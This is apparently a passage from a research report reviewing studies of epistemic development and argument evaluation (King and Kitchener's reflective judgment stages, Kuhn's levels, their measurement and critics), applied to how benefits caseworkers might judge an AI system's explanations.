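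Both respondents reason that since neither view can be proved, neither is better. That follows only if proof is the only thing that could make a view better. At Stage 3, people expect evidence that will convince everybody, and they regard anything less as a guess. One way to understand Stage 4 is that people no longer expect such proof but still use it as their standard. Since no view of an ill-structured problem meets that standard, all of them fail it equally. The second respondent almost avoids this conclusion by allowing that a scientist can get close to an answer, which implies that the scientist is closer than somebody else.

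A respondent at Stage 7 was just as unwilling to claim certainty. This person placed the view that the Egyptians built the pyramids "very far along the continuum of what ...", but seemed uncomfortable calling views on such a question right or wrong and preferred to call them more or less reasonable. People at both stages accept that they can't know for sure, but only the Stage 7 respondent ranks the views. In King and Kitchener's account, people gradually learn to do this. At Stage 5 they can weigh evidence within one context, by its own rules, and at Stage 6 they start to compare evidence across contexts.

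Reflective thinkers can still trust other people. A second Stage 7 respondent was skeptical of everything written for the public, and even of writing for professionals, but relied on journalists who seemed reputable and made measured judgments, and read widely to see where reputable people agreed and where the evidence was strongest. The Stage 2 speaker who believes whatever is on the news also depends on other people, but the Stage 7 respondent can explain why a source deserves trust and checks it against others. An overseer needs a similar attitude, because no caseworker can personally verify every fact in forty files.

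The stages describe the standard a person applies to a claim, not how often that person is right. A pupil who believes a good teacher may know more about the pyramids than a reflective adult who has never read about them.

### The ten-year study

If the stages form a sequence, each person should move up through them over time. To test this, King and Kitchener interviewed 80 people in 1977 and invited them back in 1979, 1983 and 1987. By 1987, 53 remained. The participants started as high-school juniors, college juniors or third-year doctoral students. The researchers matched the two younger groups to the doctoral students on gender and academic aptitude, so that differences between the groups wouldn't simply reflect ability. The scores are averages on the seven-stage scale.

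| Group in 1977 | Mean in 1977 | Mean in 1987 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school juniors | 2.77 | 5.29 | +2.52 |
| College juniors | 3.76 | 5.05 | +1.29 |
| Doctoral students | 5.67 | 6.21 | +0.54 |

Even the fastest group gained only about a quarter of a stage a year. Individual scores also rose, somewhat unevenly. One high-school student went from 3.17 to 3.96, then 5.67 and finally 6.59. One college student fell from 3.92 to 3.63 before reaching 4.96.

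King and Kitchener also describe six other longitudinal studies, which followed a total of 180 people (120 according to an earlier passage in the article) for between three months and four years. In the studies that reported how often scores fell, including their own, between 0% and 16% of scores fell from one round to the next. This is good evidence that people seldom go backwards, at least over periods like these.

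The study is much weaker evidence about what causes the growth. By 1987, all but one of the former high-school students had a bachelor's degree, and about half of the former college students had a further degree, so the study can't separate the effect of education from that of getting ten years older. A third of the original participants had also dropped out. If low scorers were more likely to leave, the averages would have risen somewhat even if nobody had changed.

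### What people score at different levels of education

King and Kitchener also summarize 25 studies that interviewed more than 1,500 people across the United States, most of them students.

| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| High-school students | 3.2 |
| First-year college students | 3.6 |
| College seniors | 4.0 |
| Early graduate students | 4.6 |
| Advanced doctoral students | 5.3 |
| Adults outside education, no degree | 3.6 |
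| Adults outside education, with a degree | 4.3 |

The average college senior has just reached Stage 4, where two unproved views seem equally accurate. According to King and Kitchener, only the advanced doctoral students consistently used reflective assumptions, but even this seems to overstate their level, since their average of 5.3 is closer to Stage 5 than to Stage 6. Adults with degrees score only slightly higher than college seniors. If caseworkers resemble the graduates in these studies, many will reason about disputed claims mostly with Stage 4 assumptions.

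These averages also suggest that people normally develop less than the participants in the ten-year study did. Its high-school group gained 2.5 stages and finished at 5.29, but the averages for high-school students and adults with degrees differ by only 1.1 stages. The study's participants were unusual. The researchers had chosen the younger ones to match doctoral students in aptitude, nearly all of the high-school group finished college, and by the last round the participants had probably already discussed most of the interview problems.

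Age alone doesn't seem to be enough. Adults without degrees scored the same as first-year college students, though they presumably had more life experience. But people who stay in education may differ from those who leave in ways unrelated to what they learn there. A larger set of results, from 8,537 students at seven American colleges and universities, partly answers this objection. Graduate students scored higher than medical students, who scored higher than undergraduates, and the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for academic aptitude and earlier grades. The adjustment can't rule out other differences, such as how much a person enjoys thinking about open questions. These students also took a written test, on which people score about one stage higher than in interviews, so their averages can't be compared directly with those from interviews.

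### Why nobody is simply "at" a stage

King and Kitchener let their raters record more than one stage for each answer, and almost always found a mixture. In the ten-year study, only two cases stayed within a single stage. Older theories, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral reasoning, assumed that a person uses one stage at a time and then moves fairly abruptly to the next.

The psychologist Phillip Wood later analyzed 1,995 scores from 15 studies to see how the mixtures change. When a person's most common stage was Stage 2, about 70% of their ratings were at that stage and most of the others were at Stage 3. For people whose most common stage was 3 or 4, about two thirds of the ratings were at that stage, and the rest were divided fairly evenly between the stages on either side. Ratings were most mixed for people whose most common stage was 5, with only about half at that stage and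 the others up to two stages above or below.

King, Kitchener and Wood therefore compare development to a series of overlapping waves. The use of one set of assumptions becomes more common, peaks and then declines while the next set is already on the rise. A "Stage 4 thinker" is shorthand for someone at the peak of the Stage 4 wave. About one in six of that person's ratings would still be at Stage 3, and another one in six at Stage 5. The person might call two theories of the pyramids equally accurate and then, a few minutes later, weigh the evidence on food additives carefully. Still, the stages people combine are almost always neighboring ones, and their most common stage was the same from one problem to another 75% of the time.

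Scores also depend on how much help people get. In a 1993 experiment by Kitchener and colleagues, participants read model answers written for the different stages, put them in their own words and practiced. They scored higher with this support than in the ordinary interview, though only up to a ceiling that rose with age. An ordinary interview therefore measures how people reason without help, which may be below their best. If the same is true at work, an overseer's epistemic level will depend partly on the support the workplace provides.

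### Kuhn's three levels

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn describes a simpler sequence that starts earlier in life. Kuhn, Cheney and Weinstock (2000), in *The development of epistemological understanding*, propose that people gradually learn to balance the objective and subjective sides of knowledge. Knowledge is objective in that claims are about a world that doesn't depend on us, and subjective in that human minds produce the claims.

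Children under about four see only the world. A three-year-old who has just discovered that a candy box contains pencils will expect a newcomer to know this too, because the child can't yet imagine a false belief. Kuhn and colleagues call this the realist level. Three more levels follow:

- **Absolutists** treat claims as facts, which are either correct or incorrect. If two people disagree, at least one of them is missing information.
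- **Multiplists** have noticed that even experts disagree, and treat claims as opinions of equal standing. *Knowing as Opinions*, a page from Education for Thinking, describes the reasoning: everyone has a right to their opinion, so all opinions must be equally right.
- **Evaluativists** treat claims as judgments. Two people can both have a reasonable position, but one position can have better support.

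Taber notes strong parallels between this sequence and Perry's. Absolutists value critical thinking because it helps them compare a claim with the facts. Multiplists see no use for it, because they treat claims as opinions that each person is free to hold. Evaluativists value it again, as a way to find the better-supported judgment. So a person who moves from absolutist to multiplist has learned something true about knowledge but may have less reason to check a claim. On a plain question of fact, an absolutist caseworker might be a better checker than a multiplist one, although Kuhn and colleagues didn't test this.

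In a short written test, 129 people considered 15 disagreements between two characters, Robin and Chris. For each one, they said whether both characters could be partly right and, if so, whether one could be more right than the other. The table shows the share of each group who mostly gave evaluativist answers about values, the social world (such as why criminals reoffend) and the physical world (such as what atoms consist of).

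| Group | Values | Social world | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth graders (20) | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Eighth graders (25) | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Twelfth graders (21) | 29% | 39% | 38% |
| Undergraduates at a selective university (20) | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Community college students, mid-20s to late 30s (20) | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| Business executives of similar age (18) | 22% | 50% | 44% |
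| Doctoral candidates in educational philosophy (5) | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Apart from the five philosophers, no more than half of any adult group reached the evaluativist level on any topic. Adults as a whole were less absolutist than the schoolchildren, but they weren't significantly more likely to give evaluativist answers. The executives did about as well as the undergraduates on factual questions and worse on values, so years of responsible work hadn't obviously helped. Most groups had about 20 people, so only large differences would have shown up.

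Kuhn and colleagues suspect that modern Western culture is part of the reason. It teaches people to respect everyone's right to an opinion, and they can easily come to think that all opinions are equally right. This is plausible, but the study did not compare Western culture with any other.

A person's level also varied with the topic. People usually accept subjectivity first in matters of taste and last in matters of fact. They then return to the idea that some answers are better than others in roughly the reverse order, starting with facts. Values didn't fit the predicted order, because some people held on to absolutist views about them and others stayed multiplist about them after moving on from multiplism on other topics. The most common pattern, found in 29% of participants, was to be multiplist about art, values and both kinds of fact. An overseer might therefore weigh the evidence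 about whether a payment is income, but still see the fairness of the income rule as purely a matter of opinion.

### Where the two models agree

The two sequences roughly match. Kuhn's realist resembles Stage 1, the absolutist Stages 2 and 3, the multiplist Stage 4, and the evaluativist Stages 6 and 7. In both models, people move from certainty to a sense that any view is as good as another, and then, if they get that far, to comparing views by the evidence for them. King and Kitchener warn that labels such as "absolutist" can oversimplify, and that researchers use similar terms for quite different beliefs.

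Stage 5 has no obvious counterpart in Kuhn's model. A person reasoning at this stage can rank claims by the rules of one field, as an evaluativist would, but may regard conclusions from different fields as equally true, as a multiplist would. Stage 4 also matches Kuhn's multiplism only loosely. Kuhn's multiplists see no point in arguing about opinions, but King and Kitchener consider Stage 4 an advance in the use of evidence because people now give reasons for their views, even if they choose reasons that suit them.

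The two models differ most in the ages at which people reach the advanced levels. On questions about the social world, 35% of Kuhn's fifth graders, whose median age was 10, counted as evaluativists. King and Kitchener's high-school students averaged Stage 3.2, and most doctoral students hadn't fully reached Stage 6. The gap probably comes from what each study required. To count as an evaluativist, a child only had to agree that one explanation could be more right than another, while King and Kitchener's participants had to explain how they would decide which one was. A person can believe that some answers are better without being able to say why, and an overseer needs to do both. "Evaluativist" is therefore a lower bar than "reflective", and percentages from one model can't be converted into stages of the other.

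### How far the findings travel

The ten-year study ended in 1987, and the 25 studies behind the educational averages had all appeared by 1994. All of their participants lived in the United States, and King and Kitchener explicitly don't claim that the sequence holds in every culture. Perry's students were men at one elite university. Kuhn and colleagues' sample was more varied, and included children from a small rural town and mostly Hispanic students at an inner-city community college, but it was small and also American. The internet has since exposed people to far more conflicting claims than a student met in 1977. This exposure could have taught people to weigh evidence sooner, or convinced more of them that everything is opinion.

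Newer work with students supports the general pattern. *College Students' Critical Thinking* introduces a test built on King and Kitchener's model, in which students analyze ethical dilemmas. By the end of their first year, 42% of students had advanced at least one level, and by the end of their fourth year 60% had. This fits with slow growth during college, though two in five students had not advanced after four years. Because the test differs from the original interview, its results can't confirm each of the seven stages.

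The model is still used in professional education. Sargent and Winton (2025) apply it to accounting students, call it the best known and most studied model of its kind, and suggest that business schools use it to decide what to change in their courses. Both of these newer studies are of students, so they can't update the averages of 3.6 and 4.3 for adults outside education.

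## How epistemic level is measured, and what critics say

To study whether epistemic level affects how well caseworkers judge AI explanations, researchers must first choose a test of that level. People score about one stage higher on a written test of King and Kitchener's model than in the interview, so the same caseworker could be assigned a different level depending on the test.

### An hour of open questions

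Most of the evidence for the seven stages comes from the Reflective Judgment Interview, which takes about an hour. A trained interviewer presents a disputed topic, such as the safety of food additives, and asks a fixed set of open questions. According to King and Kitchener, these cover the basis for the respondent's view, how certain the respondent is, whether people who disagree are wrong or have a worse view, and how experts can disagree.

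Raters score a person's reasoning rather than their conclusion. Suppose two people say additives are safe. One says the government wouldn't allow them otherwise. The other compares the studies on each side and explains what result would change her mind. The first answer would score around Stage 2 and the second around Stage 6 or 7. A rater can record up to three stages for each topic, and the most prominent stage counts most towards the score.

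Measuring epistemic level this way takes a lot of time and money. For years King and Kitchener trained and certified interviewers and raters so that different research teams would score consistently, but by 2004 they had ended those programs to work on other tests.

### Recognizing reasons instead of producing them

The prototypic interview, which Kitchener and three colleagues designed for their 1993 experiment, gives respondents help. After taking the ordinary interview, they read a model answer typical of one stage, answer questions that draw attention to its main points, and explain it in their own words. An accurate paraphrase counts as a hit. They do this for Stages 2 to 7 on two topics, then receive two statements about a new problem, matched to the highest stages they paraphrased accurately. They have two weeks to think about these before repeating the procedure.

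People scored higher this way, but a hit only shows that someone understands a Stage 6 argument well enough to restate it. They might never produce such an argument themselves, or even agree with it.

The Reasoning about Current Issues test is much cheaper to run because it takes 30 to 45 minutes and needs no raters. Respondents read about a disputed issue, such as immigration policy or the causes of alcoholism, and write a few lines about their own view. They then rate and rank short statements by how closely each matches that view. Each statement reflects the assumptions of one stage, and the score depends on which statements the respondent ranks highest.

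Respondents may choose whatever sounds most impressive, so the test includes grammatical statements that make no sense. If a respondent selects one, the researchers discard that person's answers on the issue. This check doesn't catch someone who avoids the nonsense but picks a Stage 6 statement because it sounds educated. For research on oversight, the discarded answers might be worth keeping, since a person who endorses an empty but impressive sentence could make the same mistake with an AI's explanation.

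### Functional and optimal level

King and Kitchener explain the one-stage gap with psychologist Kurt Fischer's theory. In it, a person's functional level is how they reason without help, and their optimal level is the best they can do with support such as examples, feedback and practice. Fischer expected the functional level to rise slowly and steadily, the optimal level to rise in spurts at certain ages, and the gap between them to widen as people develop. The 1993 experiment found spurts at Stages 4 to 6.

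The ordinary interview measures functional level. The ranking test gives some support, because recognizing a good reason is easier than thinking of one.

Support may not account for the whole gap, though. Some people may rank a statement highly without being able to reason that way, and a 5 on one test may not mean the same as a 5 on the other. The one-stage gap is therefore only a rough guide to how much better a particular person would reason with help.

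A caseworker who averages 5.2 in the interview counts as quasi-reflective, but she might score about 6.2 on the ranking test, which would make her reflective. Her job resembles the ranking test in that someone else has already written the reasons. But the AI normally gives reasons only for its own recommendation, so she has to think of the objections herself, as she would in the interview.

An office that relied on the ranking test might overestimate how well an overseer reasons alone, while one that relied on the interview might overlook someone who would do well with a checklist or a colleague to consult. Any label for an overseer's epistemic level should therefore name the test and state how much help the overseer had while taking it.

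### Scenarios and questionnaires

Kuhn's short test about Robin and Chris sorts people into her three levels with two questions. According to Education for Thinking, people who answer "no" to the first are absolutists, those who answer "no" to the second are multiplists, and those who answer "yes" to both are evaluativists. The test is quick, but someone who tends to say yes to everything would be placed at the top level.

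*Measuring epistemic thinking within and across topics* (Barzilai and Weinstock, 2015) introduced a more detailed test, the Epistemic Thinking Assessment. Respondents read a scenario with conflicting accounts of one topic, then answer about a dozen questions on how they would judge the claims. They receive separate scores for absolutism, multiplism and evaluativism, so a person can score highest on one and still show some of the others.

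The oldest questionnaires ask people how far they agree with general statements, without describing a case. Marlene Schommer's Epistemological Questionnaire, published in 1990, includes a statement about the certainty of death and taxes. *The Idea Behind EBAPS*, a University of Maryland web page, objects that the answer shows a student's view of science only if the student thinks about certainty the same way in science and in everyday life.

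Schommer meant to measure five separate dimensions, such as whether knowledge is certain and whether authorities know everything. *Factorial measurement of epistemological theories of development* (Fernandez and Werth, 2025) reports that later researchers often found different dimensions in people's answers, and that these explained only 20% to 35% of the variation. A shorter successor, the Epistemic Beliefs Inventory, still had low reliability.

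The table gives Cronbach's alpha for several of these tests. Alpha measures how consistently the parts of a test rank people and normally runs from 0 to 1. The figures for the scenario test come from *An exploratory study of topic-specific variation in epistemic beliefs among psychology students* (2026) and *Adaptation of the Scenario-Based Epistemic Thinking Scale into Turkish*, which tested education students in Turkey.

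| Test | What respondents do | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective Judgment Interview | Explain and defend their views aloud | Low 0.80s (median) |
| Reasoning about Current Issues | Rank ready-made statements | Low to mid 0.70s |
| Epistemic Thinking Assessment, psychology topics | Judge conflicting accounts | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Epistemic Thinking Assessment, Turkish version | Judge conflicting accounts | 0.74 to 0.86 (biology), 0.77 to 0.80 (history) |
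| Epistemic Beliefs Inventory | Agree or disagree with general statements | Typically 0.50 to 0.65 |

The interview's figure is more impressive than it looks because it measures consistency across different topics. The scenario test's figures measure consistency among questions about a single topic, which is easier to achieve.

None of these tests is precise enough to classify one person with much confidence. With an alpha of 0.8, the true level of someone who scores average could be anywhere from about the 19th to the 81st percentile (an approximate 95% range). With an alpha of 0.55, the range is from about the 10th to the 90th. Errors of this size largely cancel out when researchers compare large groups, but a benefits office that used such a test to choose its overseers would misclassify many candidates.

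### How much the topic matters

People's levels vary from one topic to another. In King and Kitchener's interviews, the correlation between scores on any two topics was typically in the mid-0.40s, so a score on one topic accounted for only about a fifth of the variation on another. The 75% match in people's most common stage may overstate their consistency, because in a group where most people reason at Stage 4, two topics will often match for that reason alone.

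The 2026 study in the table tested this directly. Its 480 participants, all first-year psychology students at a Belgian university, each read two of three scenarios, about depression, schizophrenia and how people acquire language. The researchers expected similar answers on the two clinical topics, but students averaged 2.82 for absolutism and 6.98 for evaluativism on depression, against 3.31 and 6.60 on schizophrenia. One possible reason is that students see schizophrenia as a matter of hard biological fact.

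The comparison with language acquisition is less secure. The raw average for absolutism was slightly higher for language acquisition (3.41) than for schizophrenia, and schizophrenia scored higher only after the researchers adjusted for the order in which students read the scenarios. The changes in absolutism and evaluativism may also be partly the same finding. The three average scores add up to 11.0 for every topic, which suggests that students had to choose between the stances, so a higher score for one meant a lower score for another.

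The study goes further than its results when it concludes that epistemic beliefs are not stable traits that apply to every subject. After adjustment, the difference in absolutism between the topics of depression and schizophrenia was 0.71 points, about a third of a standard deviation, so students differed from one another much more than the average student differed between topics. A topic could make everyone a little more absolutist without changing who scores highest and lowest. Even so, researchers who want to know how a caseworker judges benefits claims should ask about benefits claims, because an interview about food additives would be a weak substitute.

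### Stages or loose collections of ideas?

Andrew Elby and David Hammer, who study how people learn physics, think the variation reveals a deeper problem, which is that people have no general theory of knowledge for a test to find. They argue that people have many small ideas about knowing, and that the situation determines which ones they use. *Epistemological resources* (Louca, Elby and colleagues, 2004) contrasts these "resources" with the large, stable stages or beliefs that most researchers assume. A caseworker might think "it's true because the rulebook says so" about the income limit and "it depends whom you ask" about the sister's loan, without any belief that connects the two.

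Sandoval (2012), in *Situating epistemological development*, argues that if people put their answers together on the spot, a single interview or survey can't establish what they believe, so researchers should compare how they act in several situations. He also suggests that the apparent progress from absolutism to evaluativism may be an artifact of the tests.

King and Kitchener have good replies to parts of this criticism. Sandoval treats their model as a classic stage theory, but they had already dropped the idea that people use one stage at a time. He also writes that researchers rarely if ever see the highest and lowest stages, yet the former doctoral students in the ten-year study averaged 6.21. If people's ideas were only loosely connected, some respondents should combine nonadjacent stages, such as 3 and 5 without 4. Phillip Wood's analysis found no one who did.

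This orderliness is weaker evidence than it seems. For much of the first decade, King and Kitchener revised the theory and the interviews in light of each other. Raters then looked for the stages the theory describes, which could make people's thinking seem tidier in the transcripts than it is. The ranking test doesn't use raters, but its statements were adapted from earlier interviews.

Survey data may not settle the dispute either. In *Applying beliefs and resources frameworks to the psychometric analyses*, Yerdelen-Damar, Elby and Eryilmaz used both frameworks to interpret the same survey answers from 505 physics students. If students answer two similar questions differently, a researcher who expects stable beliefs may blame a badly written question, while one who uses the resources framework may think the students noticed a difference between the two situations.

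### Verbal ability and schooling

An hour of questions about certainty and evidence favors people who are good at discussing abstract subjects. A caseworker with sound instincts about a doubtful claim might say only that it "doesn't add up", and so score lower than a colleague who talks well about perspectives.

King and Kitchener reply that reflective judgment is related to verbal aptitude, academic ability and critical thinking but distinct from them. The matched groups in the ten-year study and the adjusted results from the ranking test support this claim, so cleverness alone doesn't explain why doctoral students score higher.

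Universities may teach students to sound reflective, and this is harder to rule out. After six years of writing essays, someone will have learned to mention several viewpoints and admit uncertainty, whether or not they reason that way when judging whether a claim is true. Matching people on aptitude doesn't remove this effect, because they pick up the habit after the aptitude test. The ranking test doesn't remove it either, since they may also have learned which statements sound right. To tell whether people reason reflectively or only sound as if they do, researchers would have to watch them make decisions, as Sandoval recommends.

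### Whose standards are at the top?

The highest stages describe someone who weighs evidence from several perspectives and revises conclusions when new evidence appears, much as Western universities teach people to do. Sandoval complains that the field has largely ignored how culture shapes ideas about knowledge. King and Kitchener don't claim that their sequence is universal, but that leaves open how a researcher should interpret a low score from somebody who grew up with other standards.

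A respondent who settles disputes by asking the elders of her community might score at Stage 2 if she can't explain to a stranger why they deserve trust, even if they are usually right. Getting consistent answers in other countries does little to resolve this problem. The Turkish version of the scenario test, for example, has good reliability, but that doesn't show that evaluativism is the most mature way to think in Turkey or anywhere else.

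Chinn, Barzilai and colleagues, in *Understanding and Promoting Epistemic Growth*, include a case that challenges Western norms of science. A seventh-grade class was writing a survey about what caused stress among their peers. The students had seen data showing that low income was a common cause in their town, but they decided to go without information about income because asking for it might upset people.

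The case shows that a community can value something more than complete data. But the students didn't dispute what the data would have shown, so it isn't a strong argument against the way reflective thinkers weigh evidence.

The objection is weaker for overseers because their job has its own standards. The law expects a caseworker to decide claims on evidence, wherever she grew up. A researcher who checks whether she does this need not claim that deciding on evidence is the endpoint of human development.

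### When certainty is the right answer

Elby and Hammer (2001) question what researchers count as a sophisticated belief. Many surveys and interviews give credit for the general view that scientific knowledge is tentative. But it would be unsophisticated to treat the roundness of the earth as tentative, while theories about what caused mass extinctions deserve more caution. A good thinker should distinguish the two, but people who do so lose credit on a test that rewards the same answer for every claim.

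Critics also point out that an incorrect belief can help students learn. Elementary school pupils who think science discovers objective truths may learn more than pupils who think it tells stories that vary with perspective, even though most philosophers would call the first view naive.

This criticism applies most strongly to agree-disagree questionnaires. King and Kitchener's interview is meant to cover only ill-structured problems, and their Stage 7 respondent was willing to call one view of the pyramids very probable. But experts consider some of the interview's topics settled. Egyptologists have no serious doubt about who built the pyramids, and biologists have none that humans evolved. A respondent who firmly says so and cites the experts without discussing their evidence might score lower than someone who wrongly thinks the matter is open.

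If the causes of schizophrenia are better established than those of depression, the Belgian students who gave more absolutist answers about schizophrenia may have judged the topics well. Similarly, the caseworker should be an evaluativist about whether the sister's payments are a loan but an absolutist about the sum of the household's income, because she would be worse at her job if she treated the arithmetic as a matter of perspective.

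### Aims, ideals and reliable processes

Clark Chinn and Sarit Barzilai, who both study how people learn to evaluate knowledge, offer the main alternative to general levels. The AIR model, which Chinn and colleagues published in 2014, describes how someone handles a particular question:

- **Aims** are what the person is trying to find out, and how much they value knowing it.
- **Ideals** are the standards they use to decide whether they have succeeded, such as fit with the evidence, with expert judgment or with what their friends say.
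- **Reliable processes** are ways of working that usually succeed, such as looking for several viewpoints or checking whether experts agree.

Suppose two caseworkers with the same interview score review the claim about the sister's payments. One wants to know whether the money is a loan and expects a good answer to account for every payment, so she asks for the sister's bank statements. The other wants to clear forty files by five o'clock, finds the AI's explanation plausible and accepts it. Their aims, not their epistemic level, explain why only the first asked for more evidence.

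Apt-AIR extends the model into a set of goals for teaching. In *On the goals of epistemic education*, Barzilai and Chinn argue that educators can't simply adopt existing descriptions of how laypeople or experts think about knowledge. They take the word "apt" from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who uses it for success that comes from competence. A caseworker's success isn't apt if they accept a correct recommendation because it was worded confidently.

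The framework has five aspects. People should use suitable aims, ideals and processes, adapt them to the circumstances, understand and monitor what they are doing, care about getting it right, and work well with others. So a caseworker who knows how to check a bank record still falls short if they never bother to do it, or never ask a colleague.

AIR avoids several of the objections to levels. It allows for people reasoning differently about different topics, and it doesn't treat doubt as better than certainty. But it is harder to measure. In one of the projects that Chinn and colleagues present, researchers asked 13 young adults to think aloud while they looked at a simulated social media post on a controversial topic. The participants didn't always state their aims, and those aims could change during the task. The researchers had to redraw their diagrams of each person's thinking several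 times. An overseer who glances at an explanation and clicks "accept" would give researchers even less evidence of how they reasoned.

The AIR model also makes fewer predictions that could turn out to be wrong than King and Kitchener's stage model does. King and Kitchener predicted that people would move up through the stages and seldom go back, which repeated interviews could have disproved. Barzilai and Chinn (2024), in *The AIR and Apt-AIR Frameworks of Epistemic Performance and Growth*, say that empirical evidence supports their frameworks and that the frameworks help organize findings from many settings. But nearly any behavior has some aim and some standard, so a framework can organize many findings without being tested by them.

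A study of overseers could combine the two approaches. Researchers could interview caseworkers to compare them, then record what each one was trying to do and what she checked when she had five files to review and when she had forty.

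## Whether epistemic level predicts skill at judging arguments

If epistemic level affects how well overseers judge AI explanations, it should also affect how well people judge ordinary arguments by other people. Studies since the early 1990s suggest that people at higher levels construct better arguments, and one study found that they were better at spotting one kind of bad argument. But most of this research didn't test whether people also reject good arguments, so it's hard to tell whether those at higher levels have better judgment or are just more suspicious.

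### Explaining how something could happen

Suppose a fraud investigator in a benefits office thinks that a claimant's payments from her sister are really wages. When a colleague asks for evidence, he says that the claimant's rent went up in March, her savings ran out, and people in that position often take a second job and ask a relative to cover for them. He has explained why she might have a second job, but he would need evidence such as a payslip to show that she has one.

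Deanna Kuhn studied this confusion in her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*. According to Weinstock's *Psychological Research and the Epistemological Approach to Argumentation* (2006), she asked 180 people aged 14 to 69 what causes unemployment, failure at school and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Many supported their theories with what Kuhn calls pseudoevidence, a story that illustrates the cause without showing that it operates. For example, someone who blames school failure on uninterested parents might describe how such a parent could discourage a child. Genuine evidence would be a comparison between the children of interested and uninterested parents. On school failure, 66% of the college-educated participants gave genuine evidence, compared with 29% of the others.

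Kuhn also asked whether experts could ever know the cause for sure. People who mostly gave evaluativist answers, saying that experts can't be certain but can reach credible conclusions, were the best at thinking of alternative theories and counterarguments.

People may tell stories because they have no evidence to offer. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, tested this with 20 people who had completed at least two years of college. They asked half of them what evidence they would give for their views on 16 issues, and told the other half to imagine that they could get any information they liked. Genuine evidence made up 34.8% of the first group's answers and 57.6% of the second group's. If the totals also include answers that were neither evidence nor a story, such as a plan to ask an expert, the shares are about 29% and 42%, a smaller but still considerable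 gain. Brem and Rips developed the argument in a longer 2000 article, and Kuhn and Modrek (2017), in *Do reasoning limitations undermine discourse?*, accept their point that people may turn to explanation when they think evidence is scarce.

In two further experiments, Brem and Rips had students rate the strength of evidence that someone else had supplied. Students who saw one item per issue rated stories slightly higher than genuine evidence (4.13 against 3.86 on a seven-point scale). Another group saw eight items for the same opinion side by side and rated genuine evidence higher (3.72 against 3.12). The second group rated stories a full point lower than the first group did but rated genuine evidence almost the same, so the comparison seems to have made students more discriminating, not just harsher. All the students were undergraduates at the same university, so a difference in epistemic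 level is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Education still seems to matter when people have the evidence in front of them. In one of Kuhn and Modrek's questions, a Dr. Rawls blames tanning salons for high cancer rates in cities, and people choose the best argument against him:

- A: air pollution is a more likely cause
- B: cancer also strikes plenty of people who never use a tanning salon
- C: plenty of tanning-salon customers who live outside the city stay free of cancer

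The intended answer is C, because A only asserts an alternative cause and B could be true even if tanning salons are one of several causes. Among adults at a train station who consistently preferred one type of argument, about 1 of 16 high-school graduates, 2 of 12 college graduates and 7 of 13 people with postgraduate degrees preferred C.

The groups are very small. C isn't a strong argument either, because a cause doesn't always produce its effect. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but many smokers never get it. Kuhn and Modrek acknowledge that a scientifically trained reader could reasonably reject all three options. They also recorded education but not epistemic level, so their results don't show which of the two made the difference.

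### Spotting fallacies

In the studies closest to an overseer's task, people try to find the fault in someone else's argument. The arguments are informal fallacies, which can sound persuasive even though the reason doesn't support the conclusion. In one scenario that Weinstock reproduces, two students debate whether aliens exist, and one concludes that they do because no one has proved they don't. This is an argument from ignorance. The studies also used attacks on the opponent's character and appeals to what most people believe.

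Weinstock, Neuman and Tabak (2004), in *Missing the point or missing the norms?*, gave 281 middle and high school students two tasks. In one, the students had to identify the fallacies in scenarios. In the other, they read a description of a discussion aimed at establishing the truth and said whether it would be legitimate there to attack the person, appeal to popularity or argue from ignorance. Students who knew that these moves were illegitimate were better at finding them in the scenarios. More students could tell that something was wrong with an argument than could say what was wrong.

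This study measured knowledge of the rules of argument, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about epistemic level. The two tasks also overlap heavily. A student who says that arguing from ignorance is illegitimate needs little further reasoning to object to Deanna. The result suggests that teaching the rules might help, but it doesn't show that someone needs a particular view of knowledge to learn them.

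Weinstock, Neuman and Glassner studied epistemic level itself in 2006, using a written test based on the one about Robin and Chris. Evaluativist adolescents were significantly more likely than other adolescents to identify the argument from ignorance. Weinstock's review reports no such advantage for the other two fallacies.

The researchers' explanation is that only the argument from ignorance depends on a standard of proof. Students usually objected to the other two on social grounds, saying that it wasn't nice to say bad things about people, or that you shouldn't jump off a building because others do. Someone can reject a personal attack for being rude without noticing that it is irrelevant. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean epistemic level helps mainly when the fault concerns what counts as proof. But the researchers seem to have proposed it after seeing the results, so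 it needs a new test.

The study also took grade level and cognitive ability into account. Weinstock says, based on this and other research, that epistemological beliefs, general cognitive ability and years of schooling each separately predict argument skill. So the advantage at higher levels doesn't seem to come only from being older or cleverer. But his review gives no effect sizes for either fallacy study, and a statistically significant difference could be too small to matter when an office chooses its staff.

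A later study, Lee and Chan's *Cross-Sectional Study on Chinese Secondary School Students’ Epistemic Beliefs and Fallacy Identification* (2017), tested 146 students in grades 7 to 11. In an analysis of all the variables together, students' grade level predicted how well they identified inappropriate appeals to authority, but their epistemic beliefs did not.

This doesn't refute the 2006 result, because Lee and Chan didn't compare evaluativists with multiplists. They used a 14-item questionnaire that scored four dimensions of belief separately. With a sample of 146, they also had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.23 or larger. Still, a large and general effect of epistemic level on spotting fallacies would probably have shown up in some form.

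### How jurors defend a verdict

Jurors, like caseworkers, must decide disputed questions on incomplete evidence. In 1994, Kuhn, Weinstock and Flaton gave the participants in Kuhn's earlier study a summary of the testimony in a murder trial and asked them to choose a verdict and defend it. People who were absolutely certain of their verdict were worse at arguing against the alternatives and at thinking of objections to their own choice. They were also more likely to choose one of the two extreme verdicts that the lawyers had argued for.

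The researchers treated certainty as a sign of an absolutist view of knowledge, but someone might be certain just because the case looked clear. In 2003, Weinstock and Cronin therefore measured epistemic level separately. They gave people two historians' conflicting accounts of the fictional "Fifth Livian War", so nobody could already know the answer. They asked whether both accounts could be right, whether anyone could be certain what happened, and whether another historian would tell the story differently. The participants then defended verdicts in two criminal cases.

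According to Weinstock, fewer than half of the absolutists showed skill in each part of the task, compared with well over half of the multiplists. Evaluativists did only slightly better than multiplists. People who thought someone could be certain about the war also tended to be more certain of their verdicts, which supports the idea that certainty partly reflects a general view of knowledge.

The biggest improvement therefore came between the absolutist and multiplist levels. This is some evidence against the idea that multiplists have little use for critical thinking. Weinstock suggests that multiplists expect objections because they realize other interpretations exist, even though they doubt that argument can settle anything. This would help a juror list alternative verdicts, but not decide which was best supported.

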